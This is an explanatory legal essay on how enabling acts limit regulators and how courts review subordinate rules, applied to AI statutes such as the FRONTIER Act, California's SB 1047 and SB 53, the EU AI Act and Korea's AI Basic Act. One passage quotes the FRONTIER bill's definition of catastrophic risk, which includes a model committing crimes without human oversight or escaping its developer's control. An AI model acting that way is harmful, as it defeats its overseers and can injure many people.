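# Rules made under an AI statute: how an enabling act binds the regulator and how courts review what it makes

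## What an enabling act delegates and what a court reviews

An enabling act is a statute that gives another body power to make rules and sets the limits of that power. The body may be a town council, a minister, a regulator or, in the European Union, the European Commission. The rules it makes under the act are called subordinate rules, and they bind people as law although no legislature voted on their wording. They include regulations, ministerial orders and the EU's delegated acts, which supplement or amend the non-essential parts of an EU law. The most familiar kind is the by-law, which a municipality or similar public body makes about matters such as noise, parks or smoking on trains.

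Many general AI statutes are framework statutes, which state aims and duties in broad terms and leave a regulator to decide how large a model must be before a duty applies, or how a developer must test it. A developer that objects to a rule can challenge it in court, but the judge will not usually consider whether the rule is good policy. Most of the argument will concern what powers the enabling act gave the regulator and on what conditions.

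### Borrowed power

A legislature makes law on its own authority, subject to any constitution above it, but towns and agencies need a legislature to give them that power. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the US Supreme Court said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. English councils are in the same position, despite their broad powers in other areas. Creer (2016), in *There should be a law against it*, lists their powers to promote local well-being, charge for services and trade through a company, along with the "general power of competence" they gained in 2011. None of these lets a council prohibit or regulate what other people do. For that it needs a specific power to make by-laws, and under the UK government's guidance, *Local government legislation*, councils must establish that they hold one before they consult anybody.

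A rule within the limits of its enabling act is intra vires, while one that exceeds them is ultra vires and unlawful, even if it is sensible. If being sensible were enough to make a rule lawful, the limits would rule out only unwise rules, and a legislature could not reserve a decision for itself.

Lawyers have long disagreed about the status of an ultra vires rule before a court strikes it down. It could be void, meaning that it never had any legal effect, or voidable, meaning that it counts as law until a court sets it aside. The difference matters to anyone who paid a fine in the meantime. The question arose in *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (1998), a House of Lords appeal by Peter Boddington, whom a magistrate had fined £10 for smoking on a train near Brighton, in breach of a railway by-law. He argued that a power to regulate smoking did not include a power to ban it in every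 carriage. The Lords let him use that argument as a defence to the criminal charge, but rejected it on the merits and upheld his conviction. Lord Irvine, the Lord Chancellor, held that courts presume a subordinate rule valid until someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities, and then treat it as never having had any legal effect. Lord Browne-Wilkinson was less sure, because people will have arranged their lives around the rule and a later judgment cannot change what they did.

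Parliament has since partly addressed his worry. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* allows a court to delay the effect of an order quashing a rule, or to limit the order's retrospective effect. The government also proposed legislation on the line between void and voidable, but dropped it, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Remedies in Judicial Review* (2026). An ultra vires rule in England is therefore void in principle, though its practical effects are sometimes those of a voidable rule.

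### Four questions

Someone who challenges a subordinate rule can attack it at four points.

1. **Could the legislature delegate this power?** Some constitutions reserve certain choices to the legislature. If the grant of power falls, the rules that rest on it fall too.
2. **Did the legislature delegate it?** The court reads the enabling act and decides whether the rule fits inside it.
3. **Did the rule-maker follow the required procedure?** The enabling act, or a general statute on rule-making, may demand notice, consultation, an impact assessment or a vote in the legislature.
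4. **Is the rule reasonable?** In reasonableness review the court checks whether the content of the rule, or the reasoning behind it, is defensible. Whether the judge would have chosen the same rule is a separate matter.

Under American federal law, a challenger can attack the delegation itself, the regulator's use of its power, its procedure or the reasonableness of its decision. Section 706 of title 5 of the US Code, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Scope of review* (2011), requires courts to set aside agency action that is contrary to constitutional right or power, in excess of statutory authority, "without observance of procedure required by law", or "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". British judges usually work with three headings, which Lord Diplock named illegality, procedural impropriety and irrationality. These cover power, procedure and reasonableness, but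 not the delegation itself, because no written constitution limits what the UK Parliament may delegate.

In real cases the questions overlap. Lord Irvine told the House of Lords that a body that uses its power for an improper purpose has probably also weighed something irrelevant, and may reach an irrational result. Canadian judges go further and also use reasonableness to decide whether a rule is within the delegated power. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Auer v. Auer* (2024), a divorced father challenged the national child-support guidelines as ultra vires, and lost because the guidelines fell reasonably within the scope of the power in the Divorce Act. Court staff, summarising the case, describe a reasonable decision as one that rests on a logical chain of reasoning and makes sense in light of the law and the facts. It need not be the only right answer. The law firm MLT Aikins, in *Supreme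 Court of Canada addresses review of regulations and bylaws*, notes that the approach covers by-laws as well as national regulations, and that the burden lies on the challenger. A challenger cannot succeed by arguing that the rule is unnecessary, unwise or ineffective in practice.

### A town bans street trading

A rule-maker can follow the required procedure and still exceed its power, as an invented by-law shows. Suppose an act allows the town of Harwick to make by-laws "regulating noise in the streets" after 28 days' public notice. Residents complain about traders who shout and run generators. The council gives the required notice, hears the objections and bans street trading throughout the town. It then prosecutes a flower seller who has never shouted.

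The by-law fails because the act gave Harwick power over noise, and the by-law regulates trading. It applies to a silent flower seller but not to a busker with an amplifier. A by-law against shouting, generators and loudspeakers, whoever uses them, would have been valid. The ban is defensible as policy, since it is clear, easy to enforce and would certainly make the streets quieter, but it is still outside the power the act gave. She would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that the legislature could not delegate control of street noise to a town council, and she has no grounds to challenge the procedure.

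Real powers have similar limits. English councils may make by-laws to suppress nuisances, but they cannot ban skateboarding across their whole area, according to the guidance to the government's model by-laws, as reported in the Law Gazette. Skateboarding is a nuisance only in certain places, or when people do it in a particularly annoying way. The US Supreme Court read a much larger power in a similar way in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (reproduced in May and Myers (2026), *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*). It held that a statute allowing the President to "regulate" importation in an emergency did not allow him to impose tariffs.

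If the legislature amended the act to let Harwick regulate "noise and trading in the streets", the flower seller's only remaining argument would be Boddington's, that a power to regulate an activity is not a power to abolish it. Whether it succeeded would depend on the rest of the act. If the amendment instead said "regulate or prohibit", she would have no argument about Harwick's power.

Suppose it did write that, but the council displayed its notice for only ten days. A court may well strike down the ban because the council didn't follow the required procedure, even though the whole ban is within the power. Under the English guidance, the minimum is also 28 days, and a council that wants to widen the prohibition after consulting must start the process again.

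Suppose instead that the council gave proper notice, but the problem is in the rule-making record, meaning the evidence, comments and reasons it had before it. The record contains forty complaints, all about generators in one square after ten at night. A ban on selling flowers at noon on the other side of town is hard to justify on that evidence, and a court could find it unreasonable. A court could also decide that the council was entitled to prefer one simple rule to a patchwork. Judges differ on how closely to examine such choices, but they should not strike down the ban merely because a licensing scheme would have worked better.

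Who can fix a rule that fails review depends on why it failed. Harwick can correct a defective notice or an inadequate record itself in a few months. If it lacked the power to make the rule, it has to ask the legislature for that power, and if the constitution forbids the delegation, even the legislature may be unable to grant it.

### What an AI regulator can issue

An AI regulator has more kinds of document to choose from than Harwick, and only some of them are law.

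| Instrument | What it does | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Fixes which models or developers a duty covers | Yes, if the act lets the regulator define the term. Otherwise it is the regulator's reading of the act, and a court may prefer another |
| Compute threshold | Sets a number of training operations, such as 10^26, above which a model falls under a rule | Yes, when it stands in the act or in a subordinate rule |
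| Test method | Lays down how to measure a model's capabilities or risks | Yes, if a rule requires developers to use it |
| Licensing condition | Attaches a duty to permission to operate | Yes, but only on the licence holder |
| Adopted private standard | Takes over technical requirements that a private body wrote | Only through the rule that adopts it |
| Code | Describes practices that would satisfy a duty | Depends on the effect the act gives it |
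| Guidance | Explains how the regulator understands the law | No, though an act may oblige someone to consider it |

The consequences of ignoring a document are a better guide than its title to whether it binds. If a developer who ignores it faces a fine or the loss of a licence, the document binds, or some rule behind it does. Codes and standards often fall in between. A developer who follows one is presumed to have met its duty, while a developer who does not must prove the point some other way. An act can also give guidance a little force. Part XI of the Local Government Act 1972 requires English councils making certain by-laws to "have regard to" the Secretary of State's guidance on procedure and fixed penalties, which means they must consider the guidance but may still depart from it.

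Many AI proposals use compute thresholds, which treat the number of operations used to train a model as a proxy for its capabilities, and those capabilities as a proxy for its risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes the advantage that developers can estimate the operations before training begins, while nobody can generally measure capabilities until the model exists. But as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, and the threshold then misses models it was meant to catch. A definition based on capabilities avoids that problem, but capabilities are much harder to measure, and developers are less certain whether the rule covers them.

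A regulator can exceed its powers even by changing a single number. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has since changed, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and lets a Commerce Department official raise it by regulation, but not lower it. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, a regulation lowering the threshold would be sensible but, under that text, ultra vires, like Harwick's ban.

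### Why AI statutes delegate, and what it costs

Delegation lets an agency build up expertise that a legislature's staff, who cover every subject, cannot match, and lets it change a rule without having to get a bill through every stage of the legislature. But delegation does not guarantee speed. The Institute for Law & AI paper describes the US export controls of the 1990s, in which a regulation defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines kept overtaking the figure, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and the unit of measurement itself eventually became obsolete, leaving several years of controls that were "ineffective at best". An ordinary American rule-making takes anything from several months to several years, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which favours government approval of AI models before release, suggests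 that the procedure may prove too burdensome for a field that moves this fast. Delegation also weakens democratic control and makes the law less predictable. Unelected officials may end up deciding which models the law covers, and a developer planning a long training run has to guess next year's threshold. The rule is also easier to overturn than a statute, since a court can strike it down on grounds of power, procedure or reasonableness that are not available against an act of the legislature. Many legislatures put a general definition in the act and leave a regulator to keep a more specific one up to date. This recovers some of the legitimacy and keeps some of the speed, but it also lets litigants dispute the boundary between the two definitions.

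## Constitutional limits on how much a legislature may delegate

The constitution determines whether a challenger can attack the delegation itself. Germany, South Korea and the European Union have explicit limits on delegation. American judges have inferred one, but they have not used it to strike down a federal statute since 1935. Canada has a weak limit and the United Kingdom has none.

### The intelligible-principle test

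Article I of the US Constitution vests all the federal government's legislative powers in Congress and does not mention delegation. As Whittingham notes in *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine*, the rule that Congress may not give its legislative power away, known as the nondelegation doctrine, comes from the Constitution's structure rather than its text. No statute can settle every detail, so judges needed a way to tell ordinary discretion from a transfer of legislative power. The Supreme Court found one in *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a case about the President's power to adjust a tariff by up to half to equalise American and foreign production costs. The Court upheld the power because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow.

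A court applying the test looks for a general policy that the agency must pursue and boundaries that it may not cross. Both must be clear enough for judges and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency needs substantial guidance to make decisions that affect the whole national economy, but very little to define a "country elevator", a kind of grain store.

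The Supreme Court has struck down only two delegations, both in 1935 and both under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute. *Panama Refining v. Ryan* concerned a narrow power to ban the interstate transport of oil produced in excess of state quotas. Congress had given the President no criterion for deciding whether or when to use it. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, the President could approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade in the country. New York poultry butchers had written the code at issue, which often made it a crime to let customers choose their own chickens. Congress had stated an aim, the recovery and expansion of the economy, but it was far too general to guide such a broad power.

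The Court has since upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates and to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". These phrases are hardly more precise than the aims in *Schechter*, but in each case the Court found enough guidance in the rest of the statute.

### Gundy and the stricter alternative

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court came close to replacing the test. A 2006 statute required sex offenders to register. Congress could not agree on what to do about the half-million people convicted before the statute passed, so it let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of the requirements to them. Successive Attorneys General changed the policy several times. Herman Gundy, who had pleaded guilty to a sexual offence in 2005, faced up to ten more years in prison for failing to register under the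 version then in force.

The Court upheld the delegation. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read the statute as requiring these offenders to register as soon as feasible, which left the Attorney General to resolve only problems of transition. If that delegation was unconstitutional, she wrote, "then most of Government is unconstitutional". Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach to delegation if a majority were willing.

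Justice Gorsuch, in a dissent joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, argued that "intelligible principle" began as a passing description of older, stricter rules and that later judges mistook it for a replacement. Under the older rules, Congress could settle a policy and leave others to fill in the details. It could also make a rule's application depend on facts the executive finds, or give another branch discretion over matters already within that branch's authority, such as foreign affairs. For Gorsuch, the most important question was whether Congress or the executive had made the policy judgments.

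An AI statute could easily pass or fail Gorsuch's test. Suppose Congress required a licence for any model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon, and left a regulator to test models and list those that do. The regulator would mostly be finding facts, so Gorsuch would probably accept the power. If Congress instead required a licence for any model the regulator considers dangerous, the regulator would also be deciding which dangers count and how much risk is tolerable. A power to set a compute threshold might pass or fail depending on whether Congress had explained what the threshold was meant to catch.

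Justice Kavanaugh had taken no part in *Gundy*, and for a while his vote seemed as if it might give the stricter approach a majority. Clarke (2026), in *TaxProf Op-Ed Clarke on Justice Gorsuch Meeting the Moment*, writes that the push for that approach lost most of its momentum in 2025, when Kavanaugh and Roberts voted to uphold another broad delegation.

### How "sufficient" became a limit

The Supreme Court decided that case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, by six votes to three in 2025. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the levy rate by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that percentage of its own expected revenue. Congress set no rate or maximum.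 It required only that the contributions be "sufficient" to preserve and advance "universal service", meaning access to basic communications for everyone. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that the levy was a tax and that Congress cannot let an agency impose a tax without a numerical limit.

Justice Kagan, this time writing for a majority, replied that the Court had twice refused, in 1928 and 1989, to apply a special delegation rule to taxes, and that the proposed rule would threaten the statutes that fund several bank regulators, which also contain no figures. Her best argument was that a numerical cap may not limit anything. Congress could satisfy the challengers by letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, far more than the universal service program costs, while a statute that set tight limits in words would fail their test.

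The case then depended on what "sufficient" meant. The challengers read it as only a floor, which would put no upper limit on what the FCC could collect. Kagan held that it was also a ceiling, because a sum far above what a purpose requires is excessive. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed the instruction if 500 boxes of pizza arrive.

She accepted that this ceiling limits the FCC only to the extent that Congress has defined the purpose behind it. If the FCC could define universal service however it liked, it could collect whatever the services it chose would cost. But Congress had named the beneficiaries and listed criteria for the services. In the majority's reading, a service must be affordable, essential to education, public health or public safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers. The FCC could update the list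 of services as technology changed, but only within those criteria.

Justice Gorsuch, joined in dissent by Thomas and Alito, argued that the levy failed even the existing test, without relying on the stricter approach he had set out in *Gundy*. The statute required the FCC only to "consider" the criteria, and the FCC had long held that a service need not meet all of them. If so, the agency could move the ceiling by changing its mind. The levy had risen from less than 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, partly because that revenue had shrunk, and annual spending had roughly doubled after inflation. Kagan, whose full opinion FindLaw reproduces, disputed the trend. Starting from 1999, when more of the programmes were running, she found that annual charges had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars.

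Gorsuch also distinguished the bank regulators' charges, which he called fees. A fee cannot exceed the cost or benefit it pays for, so it has a limit that a tax lacks. He thought even a $5 trillion cap would be worth having, because members of Congress would have to vote for it and explain it to their constituents. In practice they would choose a much lower figure.

Gorsuch's reading of "consider" is more natural, but the majority's is now the law, and it narrows the FCC's power. He warned that some existing broadband subsidies may not meet every criterion. A challenger who loses the constitutional argument can therefore still benefit from having made it, because the narrow reading that saves the statute may leave a particular rule unauthorized. The majority declined to decide whether two related provisions, which let the FCC fund extra services for schools, libraries and health care providers,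 were constitutional.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggested that opponents of President Trump's tariffs might find five votes more easily by disputing the meaning of the statute than by challenging the delegation. They won on the statute's meaning in February 2026. In *The Future of the "Major Questions Doctrine" and Executive Power*, Amar and Mazzone (2026) describe how nearly all the justices used the tariff case to debate the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect clear wording before they accept that Congress has delegated a decision of great economic or political significance.

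Some lawyers still expect the constitutional limit to revive. Schoenbrod (2025), a law professor who has proposed his own test for limiting delegations, argues that *Consumers' Research* lays the groundwork for such a test. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* (2026), Gorsuch appeared to return to limits on delegation in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that all three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* stressed context and the need for more guidance when the delegated power is larger, points that lower courts may develop. An AI developer challenging a statute would probably start with that argument, since a power to regulate the whole AI industry is large.

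Kavanaugh raised a separate worry about independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss. He suggested either removing that protection or applying a stricter delegation test to these agencies. In June 2026 the Court struck down most protections for agency independence (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*), which leaves much less reason to adopt his stricter test.

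### Written limits in Germany, South Korea and the European Union

Article 80(1) of Germany's Basic Law, its constitution of 1949, allows a federal statute to authorise the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to make regulations, but the statute must specify the content, purpose and extent of the power. This requirement was partly a response to the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

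In the *Southwest State* case of 1951, the Federal Constitutional Court said that a power is too vague if nobody can foresee in which cases and with what tendency the executive will use it, or what the regulations could contain. The court has since relaxed this test somewhat. Judges may work out a power's content, purpose and extent from the statute as a whole, including its history, and they demand more precision when the regulations intrude further on people's rights.

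German judges still enforce limits on delegation. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of a beef-labelling statute that let a ministry decide by regulation which breaches of EU labelling rules were crimes, so far as this was necessary to enforce those rules. The court held that parliament had to make that choice itself. In *Gundy*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court upheld a power of the Attorney General that also determined who could go to prison.

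South Korea has a similar rule. Article 75 of its Constitution allows the President to issue decrees on matters that an act delegates "with the scope specifically defined". The Constitutional Court asks whether someone reading the act could predict the outline of the decree. It applies this test strictly to crimes and taxes, and more leniently to technical subjects that change quickly. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The Act doesn't state that level, but it specifies what is measured and which duties apply once a system reaches it.

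Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission's delegated acts may cover only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The EU legislature must set out the essential elements in the law itself and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

The leading case on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), decided by the Court of Justice in 2012. The Schengen Borders Code, an EU law on border control, allowed additional measures on border surveillance. The Council used this power to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. Under those rules, border guards could stop and search ships, apprehend the people aboard and take them to a country outside the EU. The European Parliament objected that only the legislature could confer such powers. The Court annulled the rules because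 they involved political choices between conflicting interests and could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The delegation predated Article 290, but the Court had applied the essential-elements rule since 1970.

The Court also held that whether an element is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review. The legislature therefore cannot make a political choice delegable just by calling it technical. A compute threshold is probably a non-essential element if the law already explains its purpose. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act. It would be much harder to defend a delegated act that allowed officials to enter a developer's offices and seize its models.

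### Britain and Canada

Britain has no constitutional limit on how much Parliament may delegate because of parliamentary sovereignty, the principle that Parliament can make or repeal any law and no court can set its acts aside. Parliament can therefore give a minister very wide powers. During the First World War, an act of 1914 let the government make regulations "for securing the public safety and the defence of the realm". The government used one of these regulations to intern Arthur Zadig, a naturalised British subject born in Germany, without trial. In *R v Halliday* (1917), the House of Lords upheld his detention, with one judge dissenting.

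British judges cannot strike down Parliament's delegation of power, but they can hold that a regulation falls outside the words of the act, and they often read wide powers narrowly when important rights are at stake. The check on the delegation itself is political. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines bills for inappropriate delegations, but ministers may ignore its advice.

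Canada has a written constitution, but its courts largely adopted the British approach. In *Re Gray* (1918), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a wartime cabinet order that cancelled exemptions from conscription, although Parliament had granted those exemptions by statute. Canadian judges do hold that Parliament may not abdicate its role, but this limit is weak because a Parliament that can repeal the enabling act has kept its own power.

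The *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021) tested that limit on a modern framework statute. The Act put a charge on fuel and a carbon price on heavy industry in provinces whose own pricing the cabinet judged too lax. The cabinet could also make regulations that overrode the Act's own provisions on the fuel charge. A power to amend an act of the legislature by subordinate rule is called a Henry VIII power.

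Most of the case concerned whether the matter belonged to Parliament or the provinces. On delegation, Chief Justice Wagner's majority relied on precedents going back to 1918. It also noted that the cabinet had to serve the Act's purpose and treat the stringency of a province's carbon pricing as the primary factor, and that courts could review whether it had done so. Justice Côté, writing alone, would have struck the Act down because it set no meaningful limits on the cabinet. She thought a power to amend a statute by regulation was unconstitutional in itself. Her concern had some basis, since in 2025 the government reduced the fuel charge to zero by regulation, without waiting for Parliament to repeal it.

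### One clause in six legal systems

Suppose an AI statute provides that "the regulator may make such rules as it considers necessary for safe AI", and nothing else in the statute defines safety, identifies the AI systems it covers or limits what the rules may contain.

| Legal system | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Doubtful | Congress has stated an aim but set no clear boundaries, and the power covers a whole industry |
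| Germany | Invalid | The clause has a purpose, but nobody could foresee the content or extent of the rules |
| South Korea | Invalid | The act does not define the scope specifically enough to predict the rules |
| European Union | Invalid | The clause hands over essential choices and has no defined scope or duration |
| Canada | Valid | Parliament can still repeal or amend the power, though the subject must be within federal jurisdiction |
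| United Kingdom | Valid | No court can strike down Parliament's grant of power |

In three of these systems, the clause also gives the power to the wrong body. Article 80(1) does not mention regulators, so a German statute would have to authorise the government or a minister, and could then allow them to pass the power on by regulation. The Korean Constitution gives decree-making power to the President, and lesser rule-making powers to the prime minister and ministers. Article 290 covers delegation only to the Commission.

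The American result is the hardest to predict. Like "sufficient", "necessary" rules out anything beyond what safety requires, but it sets little limit until someone decides what safety is. A safe model might be one that cannot help anyone build a weapon, or one that never defames people, or one that does not put them out of work. "Requisite to protect the public health" was almost as brief, but its statute tied the standards to particular pollutants and to scientific evidence about their effects. Without comparable guidance, the clause is closer to the one in *Schechter*. The words "as it considers" make the problem worse, because they refer to the regulator's opinion of what is necessary.

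Justice Gorsuch would almost certainly vote to strike the clause down. The majority in *Consumers' Research* would first look for limits elsewhere in the statute. A real AI statute would usually contain some, such as a definition of the models it covers or a list of harms, and a drafter can easily add them. The clause would then probably survive, but with a narrower meaning than the regulator wanted.

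## Drafting the enabling clause for an AI regulator

A drafter who gives a regulator power to make rules "for safe AI" can usually limit that power in the enabling clause. The clause can list the rules the regulator may make, require it to weigh certain facts, fix a number, set a deadline or give the legislature a veto. These devices limit the regulator in different ways, and each can fail.

Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act uses most of them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its sponsors. It was still in committee in September. In November Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The July bill would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covered,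 such as incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the updated bill leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the updated bill.

### A closed list or a general power

American statutes often give an agency power to make "such rules as may be necessary" to carry them out. Section 3 of the July bill has no such clause. It gives rule-making power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, on five subjects:

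- minimum requirements for a developer's "frontier AI framework", the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks
- licences for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger further duties
- procedures for reports, redactions and the sharing of reports with state attorneys general
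- increases in the thresholds that determine which models and developers the bill covers

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this authority "narrow". A closed list makes it easy to spot a rule outside the power. A rule about how chatbots talk to children matches none of the five subjects, and a court could strike it down without deciding what "safe" means. But drafters cannot list problems they have not foreseen, so they often add a residual item. Section 3 has one that lets the Under Secretary make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the licensing scheme. The wording is general, but it cannot support a rule on a subject outside that scheme.

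Some lists of what rules must cover place little limit on what else the rules may cover. The framework rules must "at a minimum" address each matter in section 4(a) of the bill, such as responses to safety incidents and the security of model weights, the trained numbers that determine a model's output. The Under Secretary may not omit any of these matters, but the only limit on adding others is the phrase "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". A developer facing an unwelcome requirement would argue that it must relate to a matter in section 4(a), and the Under Secretary would reply that "at a minimum" allows more.

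The EU and South Korea differ in how their AI statutes handle unforeseen uses. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, which Annex III lists under eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses within these areas but not add a ninth area. Text-based companion chatbots fit none of the eight, so the EU would have to amend the Act itself to make them high-risk under Annex III. South Korea's AI Basic Act also lists areas, for what it calls high-impact AI, but it lets a presidential decree add any other area where AI has a significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. The Korean government could therefore cover companion chatbots by decree. A company that objected would have to argue that their effect is not significant, which is harder than showing that they are not on the list.

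### "May" or "shall"

"May" lets a regulator decide whether to act, while "shall" creates a duty that a court can usually enforce. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary shall make the rules on frameworks, licensing and significant changes, but may decide whether to act on the reporting procedures and the thresholds.

A power granted with the word "may" can go unused. A regulator short of staff or under pressure from industry can leave an obsolete threshold in place for years, and a court will seldom order it to exercise a discretion. The word "shall" can force the regulator to act too early. If it must publish a test for dangerous capabilities before anyone has devised a good one, it will publish a poor one and then have to defend it in court.

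Drafters sometimes combine a duty with discretion. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend its compute thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides when an amendment is necessary, so the duty is weaker than "shall" suggests. The July bill combines the two less deliberately. The Under Secretary "may" increase a threshold but "shall set each threshold" at the level that best meets certain criteria. The natural reading is that the Under Secretary can decline to act but must follow the criteria when acting. However, a developer that had exceeded the threshold without becoming dangerous would argue that "shall set" also requires an increase when the criteria call for one.

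### Purpose and criteria

A statement of purpose rarely settles whether a rule is lawful. Judges mainly use it to interpret other clauses, and it gives them little help if it is vague or lists many aims. Article 1 of Korea's AI Basic Act lists people's rights and dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness as aims. A minister could cite dignity to justify a strict rule or competitiveness to justify a lax one.

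A purpose limits a regulator more when it identifies a harm. The July FRONTIER bill has no purposes section, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" sets a similar limit. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. This excludes job losses and defamation. It also excludes cases where a model helps thousands of fraudsters steal $2 billion in separate small thefts, which the drafters may not have intended to exclude.

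How strongly a criterion binds the regulator depends on the verb that introduces it, and Article 7 of the AI Act contains both strong and weak criteria. The Commission may add a use to the high-risk list only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. A delegated act that fails this condition is outside the Commission's power. The Commission must also take eleven factors into account, including how many people the system may harm, how autonomously it acts and how easily its decisions can be reversed. A court will check whether the Commission considered each factor, but will usually let the Commission decide how much weight to give each one.

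Long lists of factors mostly affect what the regulator writes down, and constrain its decisions less than they appear to. They help a challenger only when the regulator has overlooked a factor, and a careful regulator will write a paragraph on each one. A comparative condition, like the one in Article 7, is shorter and limits the Commission more. The July FRONTIER bill weakens its own criteria by referring to the level that "the Under Secretary determines" is best. A judge applying those words is likely to ask whether the official's judgement was defensible, and a challenger cannot win merely by proposing a better number.

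### Fixed numbers and the direction of change

A number is the clearest limit a drafter can write. People may still dispute what counts towards it, so the July bill specifies that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as the original training run. Because a number also goes out of date faster than any other limit, most drafters let somebody change it.

California has considered several ways to update the scope of an AI statute. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency replace its compute threshold from 2027. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, addresses some of the same issues with lighter duties. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The legislature removed that power, and the act instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the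 definitions each year.

| Text | Starting threshold | Who can change it | Main limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 operations | The Under Secretary, by regulation | Increases only |
| SB 1047, final version | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency, by regulation | The agency can change the compute figure but not the cost |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The legislature | The department only recommends |
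| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The Commission, by delegated act | The figure must reflect the state of the art, and Parliament or the Council can object |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | None in the Act; 10^26 operations in the decree | The President, by decree | The Act fixes what to measure |

No one can challenge California's current threshold as ultra vires, because the legislature set it, but it will stay at 10^26 until the legislature changes it. Korea's government can raise or lower its threshold without a legislative vote, though a court may ask whether someone reading the Act could have predicted the result.

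A less obvious fault in the final version of SB 1047 was that its coverage could shrink as computing got cheaper. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the bill covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute threshold and the cost threshold. At the time, this made no difference, because a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million anyway. But if such a run cost $120 million when the law took effect and the price of computing then halved, the same run would cost $60 million and fall outside the law. The agency could not prevent this by changing the compute threshold, because only a new statute could change the cost threshold. The reach of a May 2024 version would instead have grown as developers became more efficient, because it also covered any model reasonably expected to match the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024. The drafters replaced this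 performance test with the cost threshold after critics said that the bill would stifle innovation.

In the July FRONTIER bill, the power to change the threshold does not match the criteria for using it. Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary can only raise it. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then by the first two-yearly review, a model trained on 2.5 × 10^25 operations would match one that had needed 10^26 when the bill passed. The review would not help, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to determine only "whether an increase is warranted".

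It's also unclear whether the Under Secretary could lower the threshold after raising it too far. Suppose a regulation raised it to 10^27. A new figure of 5 × 10^26 would still be an increase on the one "specified" in section 2, but a decrease on the one in force. The text supports using either as the baseline. Section 3 also mistakenly refers to the threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", although section 2 has numbered paragraphs. A court would almost certainly overlook the slip, since l is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, but a challenger could still raise it.

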